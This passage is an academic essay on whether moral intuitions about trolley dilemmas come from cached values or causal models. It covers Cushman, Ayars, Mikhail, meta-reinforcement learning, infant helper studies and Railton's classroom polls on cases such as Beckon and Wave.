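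The same participants answered five moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to hide a family from enemy soldiers. People whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to cause harm to save others (r = −0.32, 71 people). Cushman and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same correlation with constriction during a stressful arithmetic task (r = −0.31, 51 people). That correlation appeared when participants rated the harm on a seven-point scale, but not when they answered yes or no. Since the arithmetic task involved no harm, both correlations may partly reflect how strongly people react to stress in general.

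### Is it the stabbing or the suffering?

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tried to separate aversion to violent acts from aversion to suffering. They asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much certain events would upset them. Nine items described violent acts without their usual results, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. Fourteen described suffering that the participant would only witness, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Another eleven described annoyances, such as hearing the birthday song 100 times in a row, to control for how easily each participant gets upset. Participants then judged six dilemmas in which someone harms one person to save several others.

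In four experiments, aversion to the acts predicted condemnation better than aversion to suffering did. Cushman reports that the prediction held even when two years separated the ratings from the dilemmas. The suffering items correlated well with a standard measure of empathy, so they weren't a poor measure of concern for others. These results count against the simple view that people condemn sacrificing one person to the extent that they mind the victim's pain.

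But concern about suffering could matter without predicting the verdict. Someone who can't bear others' pain has a reason to spare the one victim and a reason to save the rest, and these reasons may cancel out. *Not just bad actions*, a later paper, directly challenges Miller and colleagues and argues that concern for bad outcomes also contributes to condemnation. The act items have a problem too. A person might dislike firing at a friend behind bulletproof glass, another of the items, because the glass could fail. The researchers controlled for how much people mind suffering, but that doesn't control for how likely they think an accident is.

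In a fifth experiment, Miller and colleagues compared acts instead of people, varying how aversive the acts were and how much suffering they would cause. Aversiveness and suffering each had a large, independent effect on moral judgment. Pacific Standard's *What's So Bad About Harm?* describes the experiment as comparing methods of killing, and says expected suffering alone did not determine people's opposition. This is stronger evidence that people attach value to acts, though it also gives suffering a larger role than the first four experiments did.

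One of Crockett's supporting findings may also reflect concern for the victim. Miller and colleagues point out that serotonin increased condemnation only in people already high in empathy, as one would expect if serotonin made the victim's suffering more upsetting.

None of these experiments was a revaluation test, and the researchers didn't measure how the values had formed. To explain how they form, the psychologist James Blair proposes that people have an inborn tendency to withdraw when others show distress, and come to dislike acts that repeatedly cause it. Psychopaths react less to distress and have trouble learning to avoid acts that turn out badly, so they should acquire weaker aversions to violence. This gives some support to the idea that these aversions are learned, although psychopaths differ from other people in many ways.

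### From aversion to moral wrongness

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people can learn to dread an act without thinking it wrong. For example, someone threatened by an armed robber at their favourite café may avoid cafés from then on, but they won't feel guilty about entering one or disapprove of people who do. Similarly, the volunteers who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't think they had done anything wrong.

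In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) trace people's condemnation of harmful acts to their aversion to performing those acts themselves. In related work, Cushman and his co-authors suggest that people judge others by imagining themselves in the same position. This explains how a private aversion could affect judgments of others, but it doesn't answer Ayars's objection. Sam could imagine himself in the café, feel dread and still see nothing wrong with going there.

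The best reply, which Ayars herself considers, is that people may judge an act wrong when they recognise that it breaks a moral rule and also feel an aversion to it. Harming people intentionally breaks such a rule, but visiting cafés does not. The reply also fits a finding by Greene and others that using bodily force in a dilemma makes the act seem worse only when the harm is intentional. The rule against killing may also explain part of the correlation that Miller and colleagues found, since people who feel strongly about that rule may both condemn sacrifices and dislike pretending to stab someone.

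This reply makes Cushman's theory less simple. The theory was appealing partly because it explained Footbridge with ordinary learning and some grasp of what counts as harm. Now it also has to explain where people get their moral rules.

### Do different histories lead to different verdicts?

If people learn their aversion to pushing from experience, those with different experiences should judge Footbridge differently. Ayars doubts that they do. She cites research in which about 90% of people condemned the push, as did children as young as three. Boys experience more physical aggression than girls, yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. She also found little sign of differences between cultures or levels of education, although some groups see much more violence than others.

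Ayars allows that a small amount of experience might be enough. This fits the update rule for cached values, under which more experience barely changes a value that has already settled. The settled value depends on how pushing usually turns out. If boys' shoves end in laughter more often than girls' do, we would expect men to mind pushing slightly less than women, and the difference in the online study is in that direction. But this is speculation until someone measures what followed the pushes.

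The agreement that Ayars wanted to explain also looks weaker now than in 2016. In the later survey by Awad and colleagues, about half the participants were willing to push. Still, the cases ranked in the same order of approval in all 42 countries, and a theory based on personal history has to explain why.

Cushman's theory also predicts that unusual ways of causing harm will seem less wrong than typical ones. Ayars cites a study in which people condemned pushing the man with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand. The theory's defenders could reply that people store a value for pushing a person by any method, but choosing the category after seeing the results would make the theory hard to test. In an unpublished experiment by Dillon and Cushman, participants' blood pressure rose more when they thought about pulling the trigger of a pretend gun directly than when they thought about using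 a string. This supports the prediction about aversion, though not yet about moral judgment.

### Intended harm and habits of choosing goals

Ayars objects that Cushman's account of means and side effects makes the wrong comparison. It compares harming a person with diverting trains, and harming a person has certainly turned out worse. But the bystander in Switch also knows that he will harm someone, so the relevant comparison is between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. The victim suffers in both cases, and adults rarely excuse children for harm that the children foresaw. A child who pulls a toy out from under a pile, knowing that the other toys will fall and break, will probably be scolded.

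Cushman could save the explanation by showing that people sometimes store values for their goals without storing values for foreseen side effects. A 2015 experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris offers partial evidence for this. Participants chose between numbers that each usually led to a particular colour. For example, 1 and 3 both led to blue 80% of the time. Sometimes a participant chose 1 but unexpectedly landed on green and received a large reward. A planner would then look for a number that usually leads to green. Participants instead became more likely to choose 3, which usually leads to blue.

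A cached value for choosing 1 can't explain this, because the participants switched to a different number. Cushman and Morris concluded that the reward had raised the value of getting to blue as a goal. People can apparently choose a goal out of habit and then use a causal model to find a way of reaching it. Flexible behaviour can therefore involve model-based planning towards a goal that was chosen in a model-free way.

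Ayars replies that blue was both the participants' goal and a result they foresaw, so the experiment can't show whether the goal or the foreseen result acquired the value. A better test would include a result that participants foresaw but weren't aiming for. Crockett's pruning explanation avoids the problem, as Ayars acknowledges, because it depends on where the harm lies in the decision tree and not on a separate history of punishment for intended harm.

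### Rules and a larger number of systems

By 2015 Cushman was combining model-free habits with moral rules that people learn from others. In 2013 he had suggested that the two might work together because bringing a rule to mind is a mental act, which can acquire a cached value like any other act. A child who wins approval for remembering that lying is wrong may develop a habit of applying that rule.

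This revision helps with two of Ayars's objections. Sam has learned no rule against visiting cafés, and a child who has seen very little violence can still learn a rule against hurting people. It also means that an intuition's reliability can depend on what other people have learned. A rule that a person applies out of habit may sum up what others know about an act's results, including results that this person has never experienced.

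The philosopher Julia Haas considers even this combination of habits and rules too simple. She argues that moral judgment depends on at least three decision-making systems, and that interactions between them explain both how people judge and what moral experience is like. She also expects such a theory to predict when moral behaviour will break down, and perhaps to help prevent it. A theory with more systems can fit more findings, so researchers need independent evidence of what each system contributes. If she is right, the reluctance to push could combine a reflex, a cached value and a prediction of the man's death, and researchers would have to vary these separately to learn how much each matters.

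## What would make an intuition model-based

If a moral intuition comes from a causal model, the person isn't aware of how the judgment arose, and the process behind it evaluates the act through its predicted results. Even Greene allows that a model-based judgment may be intuitive, though he generally accepts the pairing that can make these two features seem to conflict. Dual-process theories usually pair automatic feelings with cached values and conscious reasoning with planning.

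### Consciousness and prediction

In the table below, "conscious" refers to the steps that lead to a judgment. A person is usually aware of the judgment itself in all four cases.

| | Uses a model | Uses no model |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Planning a route on paper; working out whom a lie would hurt | Applying a rule against lying without considering what the lie would lead to |
| Unconscious | Sensing the way home; expecting a dropped glass to fall; perhaps hearing that a sentence is wrong | Pressing a lever out of habit; dreading a push because past pushes ended badly |

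*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, separates the two questions for bodily movement. It proposes that people store each movement together with the sensations that followed it. They later produce the movement by activating the memory of the effect they want, which may happen with or without conscious experience. The argument relies partly on a lack of evidence that conscious experience matters much in controlling action, so it is better evidence that unconscious planning is possible than that it is common.

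The best evidence for an unconscious model comes from navigation. Railton reviews brain recordings from rats learning mazes. While a rat rests or sleeps, its mental map becomes active along paths through the maze, including some directions and short cuts it never took. When the rat is awake and reaches an important fork, activity runs briefly ahead down each arm. If the rat picks one arm and doesn't hear the food tray open, activity can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. Cached values alone could not produce this behaviour, because they don't record where anything is.

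The activity at the fork is stronger evidence than the activity during rest because it happens while the rat is choosing. A resting rat might be using its map to retrain cached values, as a Dyna learner does, and then choose without consulting the map. Railton reports the activity at the fork in rats that had explored the maze but were not yet overtrained, so it doesn't show that a rat with a settled habit still looks ahead.

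People also seem to have an unconscious grasp of everyday physics. At 12 months, infants watch complex moving displays for about as long as a model of an ideal statistical observer predicts. Children's movements also reflect more accurate physical expectations than their answers to questions about physics, so these expectations can't just be their conscious theories applied quickly. But they may not all need a causal model, since anyone who has seen many glasses fall could predict from memory that the next one will fall. Model-based evaluation also requires judging how good or bad the predicted outcome is, and expecting a glass to break doesn't settle how bad that would be.

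Grammar is the weakest of the three examples. Speakers can judge sentences they have never heard before, so they must represent something general about how words combine. But this knowledge doesn't represent what leads to what, and people don't judge a sentence ungrammatical by predicting a result. Grammar therefore shows that an unconscious process can be complex and can handle new cases, but not that it can evaluate acts by their consequences.

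### A model that only describes the act

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, proposes in *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) that people have an innate moral faculty similar to the language faculty that Noam Chomsky and other linguists posited. In his theory, people who hear about an act unconsciously turn the story into a structured description and judge it by rules they may be unable to state. He explains the trolley verdicts with two rules from law, a ban on intentional battery and the doctrine of double effect.

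In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) takes his definition of harmful battery from American law. It requires an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact with someone, and resulting harmful contact. The person who acted may still have a defence, such as the other person's consent.

In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) draws the structured descriptions as act trees. The trunk contains the steps by which the agent reaches the goal, and side effects branch off it. In Footbridge, the trunk runs from throwing the man, through causing the train to hit him, to saving the five. The throw and the collision are both batteries and means. In Switch, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the train, to saving the five. The collision with the one worker branches off as a side effect.

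The man's death is a side effect in both trees. The plan in Footbridge needs his body to stop the train, but it would work equally well if he survived. This helps with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls the problem of closeness. If the doctrine only forbade intending someone's death, the bystander could protest that he never intended the man to die, but he can't deny that he intended the collision.

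Mikhail and two colleagues found a large difference between verdicts on the two cases in an early experiment (χ² = 29.0, p < 0.001, N = 40). One participant commented, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." We would expect this if people apply rules they can't state, but also if they consult a cached value. Loop is harder for the theory to explain, because the collision there is on the trunk and the ban on battery should apply, yet most people approve of using the lever.

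Mikhail also reinterprets Greene's brain scans. Of the 25 "personal" dilemmas in the 2001 experiment, he classifies 22 as purposeful battery or intentional homicide, two as rape or sexual battery, and one as a failure to rescue someone. Only five of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas involve battery, and only one of those is purposeful. The rest cover topics such as fraud, theft and environmental policy. Mikhail concludes that participants unconsciously classified the first group as violent crimes and reacted emotionally to that classification. He is right that the two groups differ in more than how personal the harm is. But even if the classification comes first, the emotion that follows could be a cached value for violent crimes.

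The moral grammar therefore uses a causal model without being fully model-based. Putting the collision on the trunk requires representing that it stops the train. But the verdict in Footbridge then depends mainly on what kind of act the push is. With six people on the track instead of five, the tree would include the extra survivor, but pushing the man would still be battery. Results have more influence in Switch, because the doctrine of double effect requires the good result to be large enough to justify the harm.

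In Crockett's pruning account, people start from a similar description but evaluate the results along each branch. Evidence that people build act trees would therefore not show which process produces their verdicts. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) recommend act trees as a tool for theorists, which is a more modest claim than that people have such trees in their heads.

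### A cached value that a model has trained

A model can also shape an intuition beforehand and then play no part in the judgment itself, as in Dyna. For example, a doctor might often imagine hiding a colleague's mistake with a drug. In her imagination, nobody corrects the dose and the patient gets worse. After a while, the thought of hiding a mistake feels wrong immediately, without her having to picture the patient.

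Now suppose her hospital installs a system that catches every such mistake before the patient receives the drug. Hiding a mistake may still be wrong, but it no longer endangers anyone. If her feeling comes from a model she consults each time, it should weaken as soon as she understands the change. If it is a cached value, it should stay just as strong until she has imagined the new situation, probably several times.

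Researchers could tell these apart by varying the time between the news and the judgment. If the judgment changes only after a quiet interval, that suggests retraining, especially if a demanding task during the interval prevents the change. An immediate change suggests that the person is using the model directly.

### A model that reward has trained

Conversely, model-free learning can train a system that then behaves as though it uses a model. Jane Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) with a recurrent neural network, a program that feeds its own activity back into itself and so can carry information from one choice to the next.

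The training method is called meta-reinforcement learning. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes how the network is trained on batches of short episodes, with the training algorithm adjusting the network's connections using a correction calculated across the whole batch. The network gradually gets better at learning within an episode. When Wang and colleagues then stopped changing the connections, the network still adapted to new problems because its activity retained information about what had happened so far.

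One of these problems was the two-step task, which in a simple version has the player choose A or B. A usually leads to the left-hand place and B to the right-hand place, but occasionally either can lead to the other place. The chance of a reward at each place changes over time. Suppose a player chooses A, unexpectedly ends up on the right and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the better way to reach the right-hand place. The trained network's choices followed the model-based pattern, although its training had been model-free.

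Moral learning could work in a similar way. A child might be praised and scolded while playing with many children, some of whom love rough games while others hate them. A single stored value for wrestling would often mislead her. She would do better if she learned to predict what will upset a new playmate from his first few reactions. She might then feel that wrestling with a particular boy would be wrong, even though no one had ever punished her for wrestling with him. So even if people learn morality entirely from reward and punishment, their intuitions need not be cached values.

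Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in roughly this way. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) calls the evidence for such proposals scarce and adds an experiment in which mice chose between options whose chances of reward sometimes reversed. Over many sessions, the mice became better at adjusting to the reversals. This improvement required changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Once the mice were experts, they could adjust from trial to trial without such changes, but switching off the region impaired their performance. This supports the idea that slow learning can build a faster learner, but it doesn't show that the faster learner has a causal model, because the mice could do the task by adjusting the values of the options.

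### Changing what an act leads to

Researchers can adapt the two revaluation tests to moral judgment. Suppose that because of a wiring fault, a button in Ben's hall turns off the lamp in his neighbour's flat. The neighbour finds this funny, and nobody minds when Ben presses it. Then the neighbour becomes terrified of the dark. This is outcome revaluation, so people who immediately feel that Ben shouldn't press the button aren't relying only on a cached value for pressing it. They may still be using a successor representation.

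Suppose instead that an electrician accidentally connects the button to the neighbour's breathing machine. This is transition revaluation, and if people immediately condemned pressing the button, that would count against a successor representation too.

However, people might pass by redescribing the act. Once they understand the new wiring, they may see pressing the button as cutting off someone's air, which they already strongly associate with wrongness. They would then have used their model only to identify the kind of act, as in Mikhail's theory. Researchers could check this by varying the risk while keeping the kind of act the same. For example, the machine could have a backup battery that works nine times in ten, or one that works only half the time. If people's condemnation rises steadily with the risk, they are probably evaluating the result, but if it stays the same, they are probably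 evaluating the kind of act.

Someone with a model might fail a revaluation test because of disbelief or habit, or because the model is closed. A closed model works unconsciously and cannot be corrected by what the person is told or reasons out. Greene's example is grammar. If a different construction suddenly became correct, it would still sound wrong, whereas a driver who hears that an event has moved takes another route. Researchers who only tell people about a change could therefore mistake a closed model for a cached value. Letting people watch the change happen would be a fairer test.

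### New cases and hidden motives

Another test is how people judge a familiar action when it has an unfamiliar effect. Suppose a visitor opens a darkroom curtain while a photographer is developing the only pictures of a wedding. Opening curtains is normally harmless, and few people have had to judge it in a darkroom. But anyone who knows that light ruins undeveloped film can see that the visitor shouldn't open this one.

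Someone could also reach the correct verdict because the case resembles others in which a person spoils someone else's work. A better test pairs this case with one that looks almost the same but has a different causal structure. Suppose the photographer has finished processing the film, so light can no longer damage it. Someone with a causal model should condemn opening the curtain only in the original case, while someone who relies on resemblance should react in much the same way to both.

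Even this test can't completely rule out cached values, because a large enough set of them can imitate a model. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) describes a network that does something like this. One part learns to infer which place currently offers the better chance of reward, and another learns from reward which act to choose, given that inference. The network reproduced data from animals whose choices suggested they were making such inferences.

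In the simple two-step task, such a learner needs only four cached values: those of A and B when the left is better, and those of A and B when the right is better. After an unexpected reward on the right, it infers that the right is now better and switches to B, which has the higher stored value in that situation. It does this without predicting where B leads, although its behavior looks like planning. If A and B swap destinations without warning, all four values become wrong and it has to learn them again.

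*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) uses a version of the task that announces such swaps. This is a harder test, but a learner with enough practice could store eight values, four for each arrangement. The paper's network has one pathway that favours simple habits and another that departs from them to reach goals. The first pathway's choices look model-free and the second's look model-based, so a single trained network can show both patterns. The pattern of choices alone is therefore weak evidence about how a learner computes them.

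Imitation becomes harder as more features matter. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways, and nobody could learn a separate value for each combination from experience. A learner with cached values would have to generalise from the combinations it had met. It would probably make mistakes where the effect of one feature depends on another, as the effect of opening the curtain depends on the state of the film. If someone judged many such cases correctly, a causal model would be the more plausible explanation, though some networks also generalise well without an explicit model.

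Researchers can also test whether people infer motives from acts. Someone with a causal model of people can predict behaviour from motives and infer motives from behaviour. Railton cites evidence that infants of 16 to 18 months can infer what a person was trying to do even when the attempt fails.

Suppose a man finds a wallet in the street and looks around before picking it up. Suppose also that one finder in ten intends to steal, that 90% of thieves look around first, and that 10% of honest finders do. The probability that he is a thief is then:

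P(thief | looks around) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Looking around has raised the probability that the man is a thief from 10% to 50%. Suppose someone nearby then shouts that they lost a wallet. Honest finders will look for the owner, so perhaps 90% of them look around too. The probability that he is a thief is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81), or 10%, so his behaviour is no longer evidence against him. A person with a model of motives should become less suspicious when they hear the shout, whereas a stored association between looking around and guilt would leave them just as suspicious.

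Passing this test suggests that someone has a model of other people, but it doesn't show that they evaluate acts by predicting their results. They might use the model to recognise a theft and then condemn it because of a cached value for stealing. The test also measures judgments of the man's character, which can differ from judgments of his act. A thief might hand the wallet back because a police officer is watching, and people could approve of the act while still thinking badly of him.

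### Keeping the judgment intuitive

People can easily pass all of these tests by reasoning. Given a minute to think, most adults could work out that the button has become dangerous or that the film is safe, but this would show only that they can reason with a causal model. A judgment shows that an intuition is model-based only if it comes quickly and without awareness of the steps. In the experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, for instance, the slower answers to changed links may have come from deliberate planning.

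Researchers could set a short time limit, give participants a second task that occupies working memory, or ask them afterwards how they reached their verdicts. None of these methods is conclusive, because conscious thought can be quick and people may invent reasons after an intuitive judgment. The evidence would be more convincing if participants still passed the tests under time pressure and with a second task, but could not say what had changed their minds.

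The timing of the news is also a problem. People who learn about the new wiring well before they judge Ben may reason about it in advance and later remember their conclusion, but if they learn about it at the last moment, an unconscious model may not have time to update. Watching the change happen gives a closed model a better chance to learn, but it also gives people experience that could form new cached values. Researchers could let people watch what the rewired button does while nobody is pressing it, keep them busy with an unrelated task, and then ask for a quick verdict on Ben. Nobody would have rewarded or punished a press under the new wiring, and the task would leave people little chance to imagine one.

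## Railton's trolley cases and the modelling of character

Railton argues that many moral intuitions come from causal models. He relies on research with infants, on how long the reluctance to push in Footbridge has lasted among people who study the case, and on new trolley cases that he put to his students. He doesn't support the claim with revaluation tests.

### Intuition as the summary of a model

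On Railton's account, people build a single broad model of the world, which covers other people and their motives as well as acts and results. They use it to predict what will happen and correct it when a prediction fails. Only the top layers of the model connect with language and conscious thought, so its evaluation of an act usually reaches awareness as a feeling that the act is right or wrong. Railton compares this feeling with people's general sense of how their body is doing, which combines many signals without listing them. The moral feeling can persist despite a clever argument because the model may include facts that the argument leaves out.

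The model also covers results that could have happened but didn't. To show this, Railton rewrites Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who sleep together. In his version, the siblings Janet and Matt decide to try Russian roulette. Neither is hurt, they enjoy the game, and the secret brings them closer. Their luck doesn't excuse them, so a harmless ending can't settle whether an act was acceptable. But the comparison doesn't show that people who condemn Julie and Mark are responding to risk, because many people can't say what Julie and Mark did wrong, while anyone can say what is wrong with Russian roulette.

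A model of other people would be a poor basis for moral judgment if it tracked only what was good for the observer. Railton thinks a useful model has to track more than that, because people's behaviour depends on what they want, not on what the observer wants. A child who notices that an adult plays favourites has learned something useful even if she is the current favourite, because the adult's favourite may change. A good model therefore represents benefits and harms as other people experience them, and treats like cases alike. Railton regards these two features as marks of a moral point of view, so he sees no need for an inborn moral faculty like Mikhail's.

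A person can represent harm without minding it, since a skilled bully also knows what will hurt. Railton's answer is empathy, because people who imagine another person's pain tend to find it unpleasant. In an experiment by Crockett and others, adults generally paid more to spare a stranger a small electric shock than to spare themselves.

### Infants and helpful puppets

If people learn such models naturally, young children should care how others treat each other before anyone teaches them to. Railton reports that infants of 12 to 16 months help people without reward. By three or four, children in many cultures treat moral offences as more serious than breaches of social rules. From about six, some children in meat-eating families give up meat because animals suffer. He also relies on the finding that infants prefer those who help others, which would put the start of moral evaluation in the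 first year of life.

That finding comes from a puppet show that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a Climber that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. A Helper bumped it up the hill and a Hinderer bumped it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months then reached for the Helper more often than for the Hinderer. Critics replied that infants might like any character they had seen when the Climber bounced. Hamlin tested the bouncing against social cues in further experiments and concluded that the preference depended on the Climber gazing towards its goal.

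Other laboratories have struggled to repeat the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos of the hill and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to reproduce a preference for the helper in a different show, in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper.

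The largest test is *Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, in which 37 laboratories on five continents showed the hill scene to infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. The analysis covered 567 infants. Among those who saw the characters help or hinder a Climber, 49% preferred the Helper. If the true share were 60% or more, a few hundred infants would almost never divide so evenly. The other infants saw a control version in which the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, and 56% of them preferred the character that pushed it up. Hamlin was the senior author of the study, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* The article also quotes Michael Frank, who founded the consortium that ran the study, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong.

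Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, are more optimistic. They cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and report that infants still prefer helpful characters overall when the failures are included. Such averages can be too high if laboratories don't publish null results, so the 37-laboratory study deserves more weight for the hill scene. But Woo and colleagues also ran new experiments with a puppet that drops its ball. Eleven-month-olds looked longer at a character that always returned the ball than at one that always took it away.

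Their other results fit Railton's account less well. When a character acted one way four times and then the opposite way once, infants preferred the more helpful character in only one of the planned analyses, and they didn't seem to find the change unexpected. When the exception came first, they showed no preference. A model of character has to allow for exceptions, because people are rarely consistent. Woo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which infants of 15 to 18 months did allow for them, so the ability may develop later.

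It is also unclear whether infants who expect more help are judging character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that they may take help as a sign that one individual cares about another. An infant could then expect the helper to be kind to its friend without expecting it to be kind to anyone else. However, Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which infants expected an individual to treat newcomers in the same way.

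Railton could accept that people learn to model character only after their first birthday, but he would then lose some of his best evidence that they do so before anyone teaches them. Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't show that infants use a causal model to evaluate acts, since they might have attached a good feeling to a puppet they had seen at happy moments.

### Why the reluctance to push lasts

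Cached values fade when an act stops being rewarded. Railton imagines that he always flips a light switch at the top of his cellar stairs. When the bulb burns out, he keeps flipping the switch from habit, but he would stop after a few weeks without light. The reluctance to push in Footbridge doesn't seem to fade like this. People who have thought about trolley cases for years, and have even run simulations of them, still sense that pushing is much worse than pulling the lever. Railton thinks this would be puzzling if the feeling were a cached value. A model that had learned a real difference between the cases would keep producing the feeling.

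The problem with this argument is that the philosopher never gets the kind of feedback that corrects the man on the stairs, who is disappointed each time he flips the dead switch. Someone who studies Footbridge pushes nobody, so he never sees workers saved by a push. Greene makes a similar point about a model-free rat whose food contains a slow poison. Telling the rat about the poison would be useless, even if it could understand, because the food loses its appeal only after the rat has eaten it and felt sick. Similarly, a philosopher can read a hundred articles about the five survivors without changing his cached value for pushing, while the shoves he sees in everyday life still usually end badly.

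Imagination could supply the missing feedback, as it does in Dyna. But imagining Footbridge properly includes imagining the man's death as well as the rescue, and the death may feel bad enough to keep the cached value of pushing low. The intuition's persistence would be strong evidence against a cached value only if people had experienced many convincing rescues by pushing and still recoiled. An inborn aversion could also last through years of study.

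In one of Railton's recent classes, 56% of 54 students endorsed pushing by the end of term, compared with 41% of 44 students in his most recent poll on Footbridge alongside the other cases. Two separate groups of these sizes would differ this much by chance about 15% of the time, but he says a shift in this direction is typical. Such a shift complicates his argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument is about a feeling and the polls recorded verdicts. A student can decide that pushing is right and still hate the thought of it. To learn whether the feeling lasts, someone would have to measure it separately at the start and end of the course.

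### Bus, Beckon and Wave

In the familiar trolley cases, people mostly reject sacrifices that use physical force and accept those that don't. Railton looked for cases that would break this pattern. He put them to students in his introductory ethics classes, who answered anonymously on handheld devices, usually within 10 to 30 seconds.

In Bus, terrorists have been attacking crowded buses. You are getting off one, next to a large man, when you see a bomber running toward the closing doors. If you push the large man into the bomber, both will fall onto the pavement and die in the explosion, while you fall safely back inside. If you get off without pushing him, you and the large man will be safe, but the bomb will kill five passengers. Of 42 students, 70% said you should push.

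Unlike Footbridge, Beckon involves no force. A trolley threatens five workers, and a large man stands on the far side of the track, where he can't see it coming. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and his body will stop the trolley. Only 42% of 38 students said you should beckon, almost the same as the 41% who would push in Footbridge.

In Wave, you can use nearly the same gesture to wave the five workers off the track to safety, but another worker will see you, step onto the track and die. Of 38 students, 87% approved, compared with 85% of 45 in Switch.

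Railton calls this method "far from any approved experimental protocol". The vote against beckoning was 22 to 16, and his description of it as a fairly strong majority is too generous. If the students had tossed coins, a split at least this uneven would have come up about four times in ten, and the true share against beckoning among students like these could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

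The gap between Beckon and Wave is much less likely to be due to chance. If the same 38 students answered both questions, at least 17 of them must have approved of waving but not of beckoning. The difference between Bus and Footbridge is also unlikely to be due to chance, given its size.

Other weaknesses don't depend on the numbers. The students saw a bar graph of each result before moving on, and about three-quarters of them were men. Railton acted out the gestures himself. He reports much the same pattern every year, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't remove any influence his presentation of the cases may have had.

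Beckon and Wave count against the idea that physical force alone explains the usual verdicts, because the gestures are nearly identical and neither involves force. They are weaker evidence against cached values in general. Cushman proposed that people also cache values for goals, and the plan in Beckon depends on harming the man, while the harm in Wave is a side effect. Railton could reply that the plan in Loop also depends on the victim's body, yet 90% of 41 students approved. But beckoning also exploits the victim's trust. Most people have learned that tricking someone into danger is bad, and a cached value for doing so would separate Beckon from both Loop and Wave.

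### From the act to the person

Railton then asked his students how they would feel about a roommate or friend who had done each of these things.

| Case in which the friend acted | Number of students | Would trust them less | The same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 33 | 78% | 21% | 0% |
| Beckon | 42 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Switch | 39 | 18% | 56% | 26% |
| Wave | 40 | 13% | 68% | 20% |
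| Bus | 44 | 20% | 39% | 41% |

Railton explains these answers as inferences from act to motive. We learn more about someone from an act that few people with ordinary feelings could bring themselves to do. Suppose that one person in ten is callous, and that half of callous people would push in Footbridge but only one in twenty of the others would. Someone who pushes then has a 53% chance of being callous. Suppose also that 90% of callous people and 80% of the others would pull the lever in Switch. Someone who pulls it has only an 11% chance of being callous, barely more than the 10% chance for people in general.

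Railton thinks people make such inferences by rapidly imagining the act from several points of view: how it would feel to push, how it would look to others and how they would explain it afterwards. Bystanders in Switch might shout at someone to pull the lever, but it is hard to picture bystanders shouting at someone to push the man. Railton thinks a person who feels no resistance when imagining the push is probably emotionally unusual.

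Railton rejects an explanation a sceptic might offer, that students simply distrust anyone who does what they think is wrong. He points out that 41% of the class had endorsed pushing, yet 78% would trust the pusher less and nobody would trust him more. If the same students answered both questions, about a fifth of them would distrust someone for doing what they thought he should do. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but because these students still approved of the push, it also makes the link between trust and verdict weaker than Railton needs.

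Railton also asked which of the potential victims had seemed closest when the students pictured each scene.

| Case | The one who might die | The five who might live | All six equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (n = 31) | 28% | 9% | 59% |
| Footbridge (n = 31) | 58% | 3% | 39% |
| Wave (n = 32) | 16% | 25% | 59% |
| Beckon (n = 31) | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Bus (n = 30) | 17% | 53% | 30% |

The man in Beckon is across the track, but the students pictured him as at least as close as the man on the bridge. Railton suggests this is because the plan works only if the man understands and trusts the gesture. In Wave you need the five workers to understand you, and the sixth happens to be watching. In Bus everyone faces the same threat, so the push can feel like a desperate act of group self-defence. Railton cites an experiment by Lucas and Livingston that fits this idea, in which people who felt more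 socially connected became more willing to approve of sacrifices like the push.

These explanations are plausible, but Railton came up with them after seeing the answers, and he calls much of the story speculation. The students had given their verdicts first, so a student who recoiled from beckoning for some other reason might then have distrusted the person who beckoned and pictured the victim more vividly.

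If the feeling about Footbridge is partly a judgment of the person who pushes, it should weaken when no person has to act, as with a self-driving car. Railton asked his students how society should program these cars. If a car was heading towards five pedestrians, 82% of 33 students wanted it to swerve even if that would kill another pedestrian, but only 38% of 37 wanted it to swerve if that would kill its passenger. He then asked whose viewpoint they had taken, and 66% said they had imagined being in the car. After they saw this result, support for sacrificing the passenger rose to 57%, and a week later it was 63%.

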